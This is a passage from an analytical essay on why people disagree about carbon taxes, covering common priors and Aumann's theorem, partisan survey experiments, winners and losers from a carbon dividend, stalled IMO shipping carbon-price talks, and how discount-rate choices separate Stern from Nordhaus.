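Aumann and the economist John Harsanyi held that rational people have a common prior, because beliefs should differ only when information differs. If two jurors hear the same testimony but reach different probabilities of guilt because of their temperaments, at least one seems to be letting something irrelevant affect the verdict.

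Hanson's argument is about where priors come from. Something caused Anna to start at 60% and Ben at 30%, perhaps their genes or their parents. Anna can ask what she would think about carbon taxes if she did not yet know which prior she would get. Hanson calls this earlier set of beliefs a pre-prior. Whichever prior she gets should match her pre-prior after it is updated on the fact that she got that prior.

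Suppose Anna thinks she could just as easily have got Ben's prior, and that who got which prior has nothing to do with whether carbon taxes work. Then learning which one she got tells her nothing about carbon taxes, so her pre-prior implies the same probability whichever prior she got, and that probability can't be both 60% and 30%. She can keep her prior while Ben keeps his only if she believes hers came from a more reliable process.

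She might have grounds for this if, for example, her prior comes from training in economics, but that training is a kind of evidence, which Ben should take into account too. It is harder to see why her genes or her parents would be a better guide to carbon taxes than his. Taylor and Bosworth (2020), in *Agreeing to Disagree Politically*, quote Hanson making a similar point about culture: if children get their priors by copying adults, we have little reason to think some children are better at choosing which adults to copy.

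Some theorists reply that a prior is more like a taste. On this view, it describes how someone forms beliefs, and no prior is more rational than another. Cowen and Hanson object that this would make almost every belief rational, because evidence rarely settles anything with certainty. Someone could read all the research, still be 99% sure that a carbon tax would increase emissions, and have made no mistake.

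A more moderate reply is that several different priors can be rational, though not every prior is. Someone who holds this view can accept that Anna's 60% is partly luck and still ask what she should replace it with. If she and Ben each fall back on their pre-priors, those may differ too, and they would then disagree about the pre-priors. I think Hanson's argument gives Anna a good reason to be less confident in her prior, but it doesn't establish which prior she and Ben should share.

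Strong evidence would make the difference in their priors matter less. If Anna starts at 60% and Ben at 30%, and both see evidence that is 100 times as likely if the tax works, they end up at 99.3% and 97.7%. But this assumes they agree about how strong the evidence is, and that judgment also depends on their priors. Anna might expect an American tax to cut emissions about as much as existing schemes have, while Ben might think the best schemes succeeded for reasons that don't apply in the United States. More data of the same kind would not necessarily bring their estimates closer.

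### What if people doubt each other's honesty?

Common knowledge is also a demanding condition, since it requires Anna and Ben to be certain that both are honest and rational. Later work replaced it with common belief, which allows for some error. If both are very confident, their probabilities must still be close.

Suspicion can grow quickly, though. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 20% chance that Anna is a lobbyist who would say 90% whatever she had read. When she says 90%, he should become more suspicious, because a lobbyist would always say it, while an honest person would say it only after reading two favorable studies. His probability that she is a lobbyist rises to 57%. His probability that the tax would work rises from 25% to only 46%, rather than to the 75% he would reach if he were sure she was honest. If he had started with a 1% suspicion, he would have reached 72%.

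Anna knows that she is honest, so she may still move to 75% when she works out what Ben read. Ben could take her willingness to move as a sign of honesty. But if he thinks a clever lobbyist would do the same, they will remain in disagreement even though neither has reasoned badly.

### Are most disagreements honest?

Cowen and Hanson concluded that most real disagreements are dishonest. They call a disagreement dishonest when it arises mainly because people break standards of rationality that they apply to others, which people can do without lying.

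Cowen and Hanson start from the fact that people knowingly disagree all the time, which honest truth-seekers with a common prior would not do. Different priors could explain this, but Cowen and Hanson think the most plausible difference is that each person assumes, without much evidence, that they reason better than other people. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors considered themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. Yet people criticize such self-flattery in others, so on this account they disagree because of a habit they themselves consider irrational.

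Cowen and Hanson observe that academics who know Aumann's theorem, and accept that disagreement is irrational, still disagree, even with each other. This suggests that people don't disagree only because they haven't heard of the theorem. Cowen and Hanson also estimate roughly that if one in 10,000 of the world's two million academics were an honest truth-seeker who followed the theory, and each academic had 1,000 long conversations with random colleagues, there should be about ten pairs who no longer disagreed on topics where self-flattery matters. They knew of no such pairs, except perhaps in cult-like or fan-like relationships.

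The claim about people's standards is weak. When a school administrator gives his own son a prize, we criticize him because we have a specific reason to suspect bias. That doesn't show that we think it's irrational to trust your own reasoning whenever you lack proof that it is better than someone else's.

Honest people may also be unable to make the necessary inferences. Anna could learn from Ben's 75% because she knew how many studies he had read and how he would interpret them, but a real opponent's opinion might reflect 20 years of reading and experience. *Disagreement*, a page on the rationality forum LessWrong, suggests that the forum's community may have lost interest in this kind of agreement because people have too much background information to exchange. Aaronson's bound shows that they needn't exchange it all, but only if they can work out what each other's probabilities imply.

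Cowen and Hanson reply that people with limited reasoning powers should still give weight to others' opinions, because someone else may have avoided their mistakes. This gives Anna a good reason to move toward Ben's opinion. But if each has to guess how much weight the other's opinion deserves, they can both be honest and still end up with different opinions.

We may also notice disagreements more than agreements. If a colleague says the train is late, most people believe it and never think of this as resolving a disagreement.

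Cowen and Hanson call their conclusion tentative and admit they have no general recipe for doing better. Their charge is most convincing when two people who know little about carbon taxes are each sure the other is biased. It is much less convincing when applied to the experts who recommended different carbon prices, many of whom have spent years on different parts of the problem.

### Paying people to be accurate

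Cowen and Hanson doubted that people usually misstate their beliefs when they disagree. Researchers have since tested this in surveys by paying some respondents for accurate answers. If Democrats and Republicans exaggerate to support their side, the gap between their answers should shrink when exaggeration costs them money.

In *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) asked Americans to predict inflation over the next year. They collected 2,017 responses in September 2024 and March 2025, before and after the presidential election. Some respondents received a fixed $4 one year later, while others could earn up to $10 depending on how accurate their forecasts were.

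The respondents changed their forecasts according to who was president. Without accuracy pay, Democrats' average forecast rose from 2.1% before the election to 14.9% after it, while Republicans' fell from 7.3% to −1.6%. Paying for accuracy made the parties much more alike:

| Forecast inflation, March 2025 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, without accuracy pay | 14.9% | −1.6% | 16.5 |
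| Mean, with accuracy pay | 6.3% | −0.6% | 6.9 |
| Median, without accuracy pay | 5.0% | 1.8% | 3.2 |
| Median, with accuracy pay | 4.0% | 2.0% | 2.0 |

Rholes and Wabitsch also measured how far, on average, they would have to shift one party's forecasts to match the other party's whole range of answers. Paying people for accuracy reduced this distance by 75% before the election and 66% after it. They conclude that most of the partisan disagreement was "cheap talk," meaning statements people make because they lose nothing by making them.

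That conclusion is less secure because the gap between the medians shrank by only about 38% after the election, so much of the larger effect came from a reduction in extreme answers. Some extreme answers may have been careless rather than partisan, and payment encourages people to be careful as well as sincere. But carelessness alone doesn't explain why payment had its largest effect on supporters of the party that didn't hold the presidency.

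Matthew Graham, a political scientist at Temple University, got a very different result. As Dolan (2025) reported in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, Graham asked more than 2,800 Americans in April and May 2025 to predict official figures for economic growth, unemployment and inflation that the government had not yet released. He offered some of them $2 for a correct answer. Republicans were 0.44 standard deviations more positive than Democrats without the bonus and 0.38 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

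The bonus led people to spend more time on the questions and made them more likely to look things up, but the parties stayed almost as far apart. Graham also asked people to write down their thoughts before answering, and the bonus made little difference to what they wrote. He concluded that the gap was mostly genuine.

Differences in the studies' questions and payments may explain the contrast. The kind of respondent probably doesn't, since both studies recruited Americans through the same website that spring. Rholes and Wabitsch paid more, and some of their respondents' inflation forecasts were very extreme. Graham combined three statistics and found that people's answers about inflation were a less reliable guide to their general view of the economy than their answers about growth were.

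Other research doesn't settle how much of this disagreement is sincere. Rholes and Wabitsch cite a 2021 experiment by Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar in which paying participants for correct answers closed about a third of the partisan gap on politicized facts, including facts about climate change. *Expressive Survey Responding*, a review of this research, calls the evidence for insincere answers on divisive political matters "limited and ambiguous." Some stated disagreement about the effects of a carbon tax is probably insincere, but it would be a mistake to assume that most of it is.

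Sincere disagreement isn't necessarily rational, either. People may believe what suits their side, and a small payment might not change that. Wang, Koh and Monninger's *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses* (2026) found partisan differences in what people expected for the whole economy, but not in what they expected for themselves. This could be because people are more careful about their own finances, or just know more about them.

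### Agreement on probabilities is not agreement on policy

Even if Anna and Ben met every condition of Aumann's theorem, they would only have to agree on probabilities. In the earlier example, each would support the tax if other countries were likely enough to follow, but Ben required a higher probability than Anna. If they talked until they both put the chance at 75%, she would still vote for the tax and he would still vote against it. Taylor and Bosworth argue that a similar kind of impartiality should lead people to agree on policy despite their different values, but this requires a further assumption, not supplied by Aumann's theorem, about how people should treat their own values.

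## When everyone agrees who wins and who loses

People with similar values can still want opposite policies, because the same policy can help one person and hurt another. A shared model doesn't end this kind of conflict and can even start one, because people who knew only a policy's average effect now know what it will do to them.

### Three households

Suppose a government taxes carbon dioxide at $50 a tonne and pays out all the revenue as an equal dividend. Three households emit 4, 10 and 22 tonnes a year, and each responds by cutting emissions by 10%. The first might be a couple in a city apartment, and the third a family that drives long distances and heats an old house with oil.

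Cutting emissions also costs money, from almost nothing to $50 a tonne, the level of the tax. A reasonable average is therefore $25 a tonne.

| Emissions before (tonnes) | Emissions after (tonnes) | Tax paid | Cost of cuts | Dividend | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.6 | $180 | $10 | $540 | +$350 |
| 10 | 9 | $450 | $25 | $540 | +$65 |
| 22 | 19.8 | $990 | $55 | $540 | −$505 |
| Total: 36 | 32.4 | $1,620 | $90 | $1,620 | −$90 |

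All the tax comes back as dividends, so the households' combined loss of $90 equals what they spent on cutting emissions. Sharing the revenue differently would shift that loss among them without reducing it. Only people who suffer less climate harm because of the tax could compensate them for it, and most of those people live in other countries or haven't been born yet. If each tonne does $100 of harm, avoiding 3.6 tonnes is worth $360 to the people who benefit.

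Now suppose each household is willing to give up as much as $100 a year for that climate benefit. If they know only that the tax costs the average household $30, all three will support it. Once they see the table, the third household will oppose it, although its values haven't changed and are the same as its neighbors'. If the first and third households traded positions in the table, the first would oppose the tax and the third would support it. Anna and Ben, by contrast, disagreed because they put different values on the benefits of joint action.

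### Could the winners pay the losers?

A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and no one worse off. Nobody would have a selfish reason to oppose such a change. The tax in the example isn't a Pareto improvement, because the third household loses $505.

Few large policies meet that standard, so economists often use a weaker one, the compensation test. It is also called the Kaldor–Hicks test, after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who proposed versions of it in 1939. A policy passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they do. The first two households gain $415 between them, which wouldn't cover the third household's $505 loss. But if the people who benefit from reduced climate harm added their $360 gain, the winners would have $775. They could compensate the third household in full and still be $270 ahead, so the tax passes.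 It would fail if a tonne did less than $25 of harm, because the cuts would then prevent less harm than the $90 they cost.

Passing the test doesn't give the third household a reason to agree. If the winners actually pay the $505, the household loses nothing, and the tax and the payment together are a Pareto improvement. If they don't, the household is $505 poorer, even though the winners could have compensated it.

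A better argument for the test is that gains and losses even out over many policies. If governments adopted every policy that passed, most people might be better off in the long run than if any loser could block a policy. This could persuade a household to accept a loss now, but only if it expects to gain from other policies. A family that drives long distances will probably lose from road tolls and parking charges as well.

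### A tax and its repeal can both pass

In 1941, the economist Tibor Scitovsky pointed out that sometimes a policy passes the compensation test and, once it is in place, so does its repeal.

Imagine an economy with only a driver and a train commuter. Without a carbon tax, the driver has two tanks of gasoline and the commuter has one book of train tickets. The tax shifts production from gasoline to trains, so the driver now has one tank and the commuter has two books. Both would most like one tank and one book. Failing that, the driver would rather have two tanks than one, and the commuter would rather have two books than one.

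The tax makes the driver worse off and the commuter better off. But the commuter could trade the second book of tickets for a few liters of gasoline. The driver would then have most of a tank and a book of tickets, which is better than two tanks. The commuter would have one book, as before the tax, and a little gasoline. Both would be better off than without the tax, so the tax passes.

If the government then considers repealing the tax, the driver would get back the second tank and could trade it to the commuter for a few tickets. The commuter would have a tank and most of a book, which is better than two books. The driver would have one tank, as under the tax, plus a few tickets. Both would be better off than under the tax, so the repeal passes as well.

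Scitovsky proposed approving a policy only if it passes the compensation test and its repeal does not. In this example, neither the tax nor its repeal qualifies, so the driver and the commuter can agree on every fact about the tax and his rule still doesn't settle whether to adopt it.

This can't happen in the three-household example, because it measures everything in dollars at fixed prices, so repealing a tax that gains $270 must lose $270. The problem arises when a policy changes what the economy produces and how much people value different goods. A modest carbon tax probably wouldn't change these enough to cause the problem, but a tax high enough to end most use of fossil fuels might.

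### Same income, different losses

If only the rich lost from a carbon tax, many people would worry little about compensating the losers. On average, a dividend protects the poor. The economist Thomas Douenne studied the increases in French fuel taxes between 2016 and 2018, shortly before the Yellow Vest protests forced the government to cancel further rises. As a share of income, the increases cost the poorest tenth of households 2.6 times as much as the richest tenth. If the government had returned the money in equal payments, adjusted for household size, each of the seven poorest tenths would have gained on average.

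But a quarter of the poorest tenth would have lost more than €32 a year, while the median household in the richest tenth would have lost only €28. Douenne found that the policy would have moved much more money between households with similar incomes than between income groups. Where people lived and how they heated their homes explained part of the difference. A nurse who commutes 40 kilometers from a badly insulated house can pay far more than a nurse on the same salary who lives in an apartment near the hospital.

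To give the first nurse a bigger dividend, the government would have to identify the losers without looking at how much fuel they buy. If it paid people according to their fuel use, it would cancel the incentive to use less. It could base the payments on fuel use in a past year, but people might then burn more in case the government later switched to a more recent year.

Sallee (2019), in *Pigou Creates Losers*, calculated how well a government could do with other information. For nobody to lose, every household *i* must satisfy

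cᵢ ≤ Tᵢ + gᵢ

where c is what the tax costs the household, T is its payment and g is its share of the benefit from lower emissions. Sallee used spending records from nearly 200,000 American households to model a gasoline tax of 10 cents a gallon, which would cost the average household $91 a year. The payments depended on income, household size, age, marital status and location.

These facts explained only 36% of the variation in what households would lose. On average, a household's payment was about $44 too high or too low. Total payments roughly matched total losses, so about half of this error was underpayment, or about $22 per household. The climate benefit was only $8.30 per household, too little to make up for the underpayments. Under this scheme 37% of households lost, about the same share as when everyone received the same amount.

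Better data hardly helped. When Sallee used a machine-learning method to select from more than 3,000 variables, it explained 38% of the variation. The simpler model explained 46% when it included the number of vehicles and home energy use, but paying people more for having more cars would encourage them to buy cars.

Sallee valued climate harm at $40 a tonne, far below EPA's $190. At $190, the climate benefit would be about $39 per household, more than the average underpayment, so the calculation would no longer rule out a Pareto improvement. But the calculation assumes that American households receive the whole benefit, when most of it goes to people abroad or in the future. In another version, Sallee raised the harm to $2 a gallon to include accidents and other costs of driving, and 15.5% of households still lost.

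Governments could also use the income tax to compensate people. But Craig, Lloyd and Moore (2025) point out in *Do Distributional Concerns Justify Lower Environmental Taxes?* that when households with the same income use different amounts of energy, changes to the income tax can't compensate each of them exactly. They also found that concern about inequality justifies only a very slightly lower carbon tax in the United States. If the harm is $200 a tonne, a tax equal to the harm would add about 40 cents to each dollar spent on energy, and taking inequality into account lowers the best rate by only 0.2 cents.

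So people who differ in how much they care about inequality may be able to agree on the carbon tax rate and argue about income taxes instead. That doesn't help the nurse with the long commute, because her loss has little to do with her income.

### Countries that want others to pay

Countries can have the same conflict. Suppose ten countries agree that cutting emissions would cost each of them $10 billion, and that each country's cut would prevent $2 billion of climate damage in each of the ten. If they all cut, each pays $10 billion and gains $20 billion. All ten therefore prefer joint action to no action, but each would most like the other nine to cut while it does not, because it would then gain $18 billion and pay nothing.

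Countries could still disagree about a rule that none of them could opt out of, because it would cost some of them more than others. Members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, have been arguing about such a rule for several years.

In 2023, the members of the International Maritime Organization unanimously agreed that shipping, which produces about 3% of global greenhouse gas emissions, should reach net zero by around 2050. They then had to decide who would pay. *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero* (Gabbatiss, 2025) reports that Pacific island nations wanted a charge of at least $150 on every tonne of emissions, the European Union proposed $100, and the International Chamber of Shipping, the main industry body, proposed starting at $20. Brazil, China, Saudi Arabia and others preferred a trading scheme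 in which ships would pay only for emissions above a limit.

The compromise, called the Net-Zero Framework, set two limits that would tighten over time. Ships that exceeded the looser limit would pay $380 a tonne, and ships that exceeded only the stricter one would pay $100. In April 2025, countries approved it by 63 votes to 16. Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates voted against it. Pacific islands were among those that abstained because they had wanted something stronger.

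Governments still had to adopt the framework formally. That October, after the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against the framework's supporters, they postponed the decision for a year (ABC News, *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*, 2026). They put it off again, without a vote, at a meeting that ended on December 4, 2026. According to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), most countries supported the core of the framework, but a handful prevented progress. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said that forcing a decision could make the rules harder to carry out later (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026).

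Instead, the members approved the outline of a weaker text. It starts with a single limit and leaves its level undecided, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). It would also let shipping companies that exceed the limit invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into a common fund, an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. The companies might earn a return on those investments. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) reports that talks will resume in April 2027 and that ships would not have to comply with any new rules before 2030.

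Most of these positions match what each country would gain or lose. Oil exporters would sell less fuel, while small islands are especially exposed to climate change and would get help from the fund. But the countries did not agree on the policy's effects. A UN study found that every option would slightly reduce global output, and that a high charge would reduce it least if much of the money went to poor and island countries. Gabbatiss reports that Brazil called the results nonsensical and that Saudi Arabia thought the study gave too much weight to charges. The study left out the economic benefits of limiting climate change. Some of the opposition may therefore have come from different predictions, though Saudi Arabia would still have had a reason to protect its oil sales if everyone had accepted the study.

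### Does self-interest explain much of politics?

Alexander, who distinguished mistake theory from conflict theory, later argued that material self-interest explains very little political disagreement. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not A Conflict Theorist*, he imagines someone who earns $1 million a year and would save $50,000 from a tax cut. If a million rich people are already campaigning for it, one more makes almost no difference. If nobody is, one person can't win it alone. In both cases, a selfish person would do better not to campaign, which economists call the free-rider problem. Alexander makes an exception for people powerful enough to change the outcome by themselves, such as Elon Musk.

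The family that emits 22 tonnes has even less to gain from campaigning. If campaigning against the carbon tax raised the chance of defeating it by one in a million, the family could expect to save a twentieth of a cent a year.

This explains well why selfish people do so little about politics, but it doesn't show that they have no selfish preferences. The family can dislike the tax without doing anything about it. Once someone is in the voting booth, a selfish vote takes no more effort than a generous one. But since one vote almost never decides the result, the family could also vote for the tax at almost no cost to itself. We should therefore expect people to vote partly out of conscience, loyalty or spite, even when they have a lot of money at stake.

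Most of Alexander's evidence comes from issues where people's opinions don't follow their material interests. Older Americans were slightly less likely than younger ones to support COVID lockdowns, although the disease was much more dangerous to them. Concern about inflation didn't vary with income, although inflation helps debtors and hurts savers. These comparisons are crude, however. Older Americans are also more conservative, which could hide an effect of self-interest.

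His main example is the limit Congress set in 2017 on deducting state and local taxes from federal taxable income. He estimates that it cost many well-paid people in Democratic states about 5% of their salary, yet they held no protest marches, and the Democrats left the limit in place when they returned to power. The example is weaker now, because in 2025 a small group of House Republicans from high-tax states held out for a higher limit, and Congress raised it from $10,000 to $40,000. They fit Alexander's own exception, because they were few and their party badly needed their votes.

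He also concedes that some disputes about taxes, labor unions and health care may be real material conflicts, and the dispute about carbon taxes may be another. In a French experiment, Douenne and Fabre found that most people wrongly expected to lose money from a carbon tax with a dividend, and that becoming convinced that they would gain financially made people 50 percentage points more likely to accept it. But many people accepted a tax that would pay them nothing. When only the poorest fifth would receive the dividend, 36% of the people who weren't eligible accepted the tax, compared with 43% of those who were.

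### Companies with a lot at stake

The free-rider argument is much weaker for companies. Suppose a carbon tax would cost ten fuel companies $100 million a year each and benefit 100 million people by $20 a year each. The tax passes the compensation test, because the annual gains are $2 billion and the losses $1 billion. But hardly anyone would travel to a public hearing for $20. A company that could spend $5 million to lower the tax's chance of passing by ten percentage points would expect to save $10 million in the first year alone, so lobbying would be worthwhile even if the other nine companies did nothing. Drawing on the economist Mancur Olson's work on collective action, Sallee similarly argues that even a small number of losers can be a serious political obstacle.

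Companies also try to persuade the public. Alexander argues that voters who believe propaganda are mistaken, and that their disagreement with other voters isn't a conflict of interest. He is right about the voters, but the company that paid for the propaganda may understand its interests perfectly well. If everyone shared a model of the tax's effects, the company's advertisements would stop working, because nobody would believe false claims about the tax. But the company would still have a reason to oppose the tax, and it could still lobby legislators, fund their campaigns or threaten to close a plant.

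An industry's interests aren't always obvious, though, and may differ between companies. Large container lines generally wanted global rules for shipping emissions, while some of the biggest oil tanker companies had "grave concerns", according to Shakil and Baertlein (2025), in *US Threatens Visa Curbs, Sanctions For Nations That Back IMO Emissions Plan*. This roughly fits their business interests, since tankers carry the fuel that a carbon price is meant to discourage. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents more than 80% of commercial ships, had supported a charge and was disappointed by the delay in December 2026. It said that companies need to know the rules before they invest billions in ships that use new fuels. It had also proposed by far the lowest charge.

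Alexander's argument applies least to governments at the IMO. There are fewer than 200 of them, and the United States is powerful enough to change other countries' votes with threats.

### Interests and fairness

The family that emits 22 tonnes might also object that the tax is unfair, which is a different complaint from saying it is expensive. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the family would still object if it emitted only 4 tonnes. If not, it was defending its interests. If it would, perhaps because rural families have no bus to take, it is making a claim that someone with nothing at stake could accept or reject.

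That person would need to know more than the size of the loss. A family could lose $505 because it rents an old house and the landlord won't replace the boiler, or because it heats a swimming pool. Many people would think only the first family deserves help.

They might also disagree about what counts as a loss, even if they accept every number in the table. After its cuts, the household still emits 19.8 tonnes, which do $1,980 of harm at $100 a tonne, and it pays $990 in tax. On one view, the tax takes nothing that belongs to the household, because it used to leave other people with the whole cost and now pays half. On another view, the family bought its house when fuel was cheap and nobody objected, so it is unfair to change the rules without helping it adjust.

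The Pareto standard measures gains and losses from the current situation, so it isn't neutral. It protects whatever people have now, including the freedom to pollute without paying. Sallee looks for Pareto improvements for the practical reason that the political process favors the status quo. Someone who wanted only to maximize total welfare would have no reason to treat the status quo as special.

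In public, people tend to mix these complaints. Before the October 2025 vote, Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues said in *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* that the United States would accept no environmental agreement that "unduly or unfairly burdens" it or harms Americans' interests. They added that the framework would require fuels that aren't available at global scale. The first complaint is about fairness, the second is about interests, and the third is a factual claim that could be checked. On the other side, Tuvalu's transport minister, Simon Kofe, refused to be "held hostage to the profits and interests of petrostates." He was appealing to justice, but his country also has much to gain from lower emissions.

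Robert and Zeckhauser observe that advocates often present disagreements about values as disagreements about data, because it is hard to persuade people to change their values. Advocates have a similar reason to present their interests as matters of fairness, since a stranger is more likely to care about an injustice than about someone else's profits. This is a reason to be suspicious of claims about fairness, but such a claim can be correct even if the person making it would benefit.

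Money can settle a conflict of interests more easily than a dispute about fairness. A payment of $505 would remove the household's selfish objection to the tax, and compensating oil exporters for lost sales might win their support for a shipping charge. But someone who believes that polluters should pay would probably think that compensating the exporters made the charge less fair.

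## Giving less weight to future harm

Most of the people who would gain from a carbon tax have not been born yet, so they can't vote or lobby for it. People alive now decide how much weight to give them. Economists express that weight through the discount rate, and raising the rate by two or three percentage points can change the recommended tax from high to very low, even if everyone accepts the same forecast of the damage.

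### The Ramsey rule

Economists often calculate the discount rate with a formula from a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher. Suppose we want to maximize the total welfare of everyone, now and later. We can use the formula to calculate how much more than a dollar someone would have to receive next year to justify taking a dollar from someone today.

One reason to ask for more than a dollar is that next year's welfare might count for less simply because it comes later. If the rate of pure time preference is δ, a unit of welfare next year counts as 1/(1 + δ) of a unit now.

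The other reason is that people next year will probably be richer, and an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Economists usually assume that a dollar's value to someone who consumes *c* dollars a year is proportional to 1/c^η, where η measures aversion to inequality. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and if η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. So if consumption grows at a rate *g*, a dollar next year is worth 1/(1 + g)^η as much as a dollar now.

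Multiplying the two gives the value today of a dollar next year:

1/(1 + r) = 1/(1 + δ) × 1/(1 + g)^η

When the rates are small, this is very close to

r = δ + ηg

In words, the discount rate equals pure time preference plus aversion to inequality times the growth of consumption.

Growth is a factual matter, so people who share a model agree on it, while pure time preference is a matter of values. Aversion to inequality is also mostly a matter of values, but the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Discounting for climate change* that people have several reasons for it, including that inequality seems unfair and that extra consumption adds less and less to a person's welfare. The second reason is partly a fact about psychology.

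A thought experiment by the economist Anthony Atkinson helps people find their own η. They imagine taking money from someone with £50,000 and giving it to someone with £20,000, but some of it is lost in the transfer. A person who thinks the transfer is worthwhile until 60% is lost has an η of 1, and a person who would accept a loss of up to 84% has an η of 2.

### Stern, Nordhaus and $1,000 of harm

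The best-known dispute about discounting is between the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus. Stern led a 2006 review of climate economics for the British government that called for strong action immediately. Nordhaus preferred to start with modest emissions cuts and increase them gradually. In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), he argued that Stern's conclusion depended decisively on combining a time discount rate near zero with a particular view of how welfare depends on consumption.

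Suppose both agree that a tonne of carbon dioxide will do $1,000 of harm in exactly 100 years, and that consumption will grow by 1.3% a year until then. The table shows what that harm is worth today, using each man's values and a mixture of the two.

| Values | Pure time preference | Aversion to inequality | Discount rate | Value today of $1,000 of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern's | 0.1% | 1 | 1.4% | $249 |
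| Stern's, with Nordhaus's pure time preference | 1.5% | 1 | 2.8% | $63 |
| Stern's, with Nordhaus's aversion to inequality | 0.1% | 2 | 2.7% | $70 |
| Nordhaus's | 1.5% | 2 | 4.1% | $18 |

If the tonne did no other harm, someone with Stern's values would want a tax of $249 and someone with Nordhaus's values would want $18. The cement maker who could avoid a tonne for $80 would do so under the first tax but not the second. Changing pure time preference alone lowers the tax from $249 to $63, and the cement maker would still emit the tonne.

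A real tonne does harm over centuries, and the two sets of values give much closer answers for the early years than for the later ones. Harm of $1,000 in ten years is worth $870 today with Stern's values and $669 with Nordhaus's. If the same harm comes in 200 years, it is worth $62 today with Stern's values and 32 cents with Nordhaus's. People with a shared model could agree fairly closely on how to value the damage their children will see, even if one of them nearly ignores damage in the 2220s.

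The actual dispute was also partly factual. Greaves lists Nordhaus's growth forecast as 2% and Stern's as 1.3%. With 2% growth, Nordhaus's values would give a discount rate of 5.5%, and the harm would be worth less than $5. A shared model would remove that part of the disagreement, but Stern would still value the harm at $249 and Nordhaus at $18.

A complete model might bring them closer in another way. The rule uses average consumption, but much of the harm from climate change will fall on poor people, who may not be richer than those who pay the tax today. Suppose the person who suffers the $1,000 loss in a century will consume half as much as the person who pays to prevent it. Aversion to inequality then increases the weight of the harm, so the loss counts double with an η of 1 and four times with an η of 2. After allowing for pure time preference, the harm is worth about $1,800 with Stern's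 values and about $900 with Nordhaus's, which reduces a fourteenfold difference to a twofold one. The remaining difference comes from pure time preference, which people have long argued about.

### Impartiality between generations

At a pure time preference of 1.5% a year, one death today counts as much as 4.4 deaths a century from now. Ramsey thought that giving less weight to later welfare was "ethically indefensible" and came from a weak imagination. Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, quotes him and several other economists who held similar views. The basic argument is that a headache hurts just as much in 2126 as in 2026, so the date is no reason to care less about it.

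Nordhaus thought this attitude came from British utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total welfare. But as the philosopher Andreas Mogensen notes in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿*, John Rawls, a leading critic of utilitarianism, also saw no grounds for pure time preference.

Tyler Cowen offered a more formal argument against pure time preference in 1992. Suppose Sarah could live either in this century, with a lifetime welfare of 80, or in the next, with a lifetime welfare of 81, and nobody else would be affected. Her living later would be a Pareto improvement. But a pure time preference of 1.5% a year reduces the 81 to about 18, so someone who discounts at that rate has to judge her living later to be the worse outcome.

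John Broome, a philosopher and economist, raises a different objection, about consistency. If pure time preference applies to the past as well as the future, then at a rate of 1.5% a death in 1926 was more than four times as bad as a death in 2026, which is absurd. If it applies only to the future, people's judgments will change as time passes. Suppose a government can prevent either 100 deaths in 2050 or 150 deaths in 2100. At 1.5%, the 150 later deaths count only as much as 71 deaths in 2050, so today's government prevents the 100. By 2100, neither date will be in the future, and people will think the government should have prevented the 150, as today's government can already predict.

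Greaves replies that this is only foreseeable regret, which may be less serious than making a plan you know you will later try to reverse. Mogensen goes further and says such regret need not be irrational. If one person believes something and another denies it, neither is inconsistent. The people of 2026 and 2100 are almost entirely different people, with different loyalties, so we shouldn't be surprised if they value the same deaths differently.

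The arguments from impartiality and from Sarah's life work best against the view that a later death is less bad. They are weaker against the view that it is just as bad, but that people may still give priority to themselves or their own children. Before turning to that second view, we need to separate out a factual reason for discounting.

### The chance of extinction

Stern agreed with Ramsey about impartiality, but he chose 0.1% instead of zero because he assumed that each year there was a 0.1% chance that humanity would die out for reasons unrelated to climate change. Over a century, this adds up to a chance of nearly 10% that the people a carbon tax was meant to protect will never exist.

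Stern's 0.1% discount for extinction reflects a probability rather than a preference, so it belongs in the shared model. Once the model includes it, Stern's remaining pure time preference is zero, and he should not discount for extinction again. The model should also include any effect of the tax on the chance of extinction, which a fixed rate leaves out.

The risk of extinction could justify Nordhaus's 1.5% rate only if humanity had about a 77% chance of dying out within a century. People who believed the risk was that high would have a factual reason to want a lower tax, and better evidence might change their minds. Nordhaus, however, gave other reasons for his rate.

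### How much should one generation sacrifice?

The economist Kenneth Arrow found the case for impartiality persuasive but thought it demanded too much. He imagined an investment that only the first generation could make, and that would give a small benefit to each of infinitely many later generations. If all generations count equally, the total benefit of investing another dollar always outweighs the first generation's loss, so that generation should keep investing until it has almost nothing left.

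Greaves reports the economist Partha Dasgupta's reply that a pure time preference far smaller than 0.1% would remove the problem with infinity. But Arrow also had a version of his argument that does not assume that only one generation can invest. Ramsey had shown that, in a simple model where capital always earns the same return, people should save 1/η of their income if there is no pure time preference. Arrow thought η was 1.5 or less, which means saving at least two thirds. He considered this an unacceptable strain on the present generation and concluded, very tentatively, that pure time preference should be about 1%. With his other assumptions, that gave a discount rate between just under 3% and about 4%.

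The savings figure depends heavily on the model. If technology makes later generations richer without any saving, people today need to save less for them. A higher η also lowers the figure, to a third of income when η is 3, but it raises the discount rate. Someone with an η of 3 and no pure time preference would discount at 3.9% and value our $1,000 of harm at $22, slightly more than Nordhaus's $18. So two people can disagree about whether later welfare counts for less and still want almost the same carbon tax.

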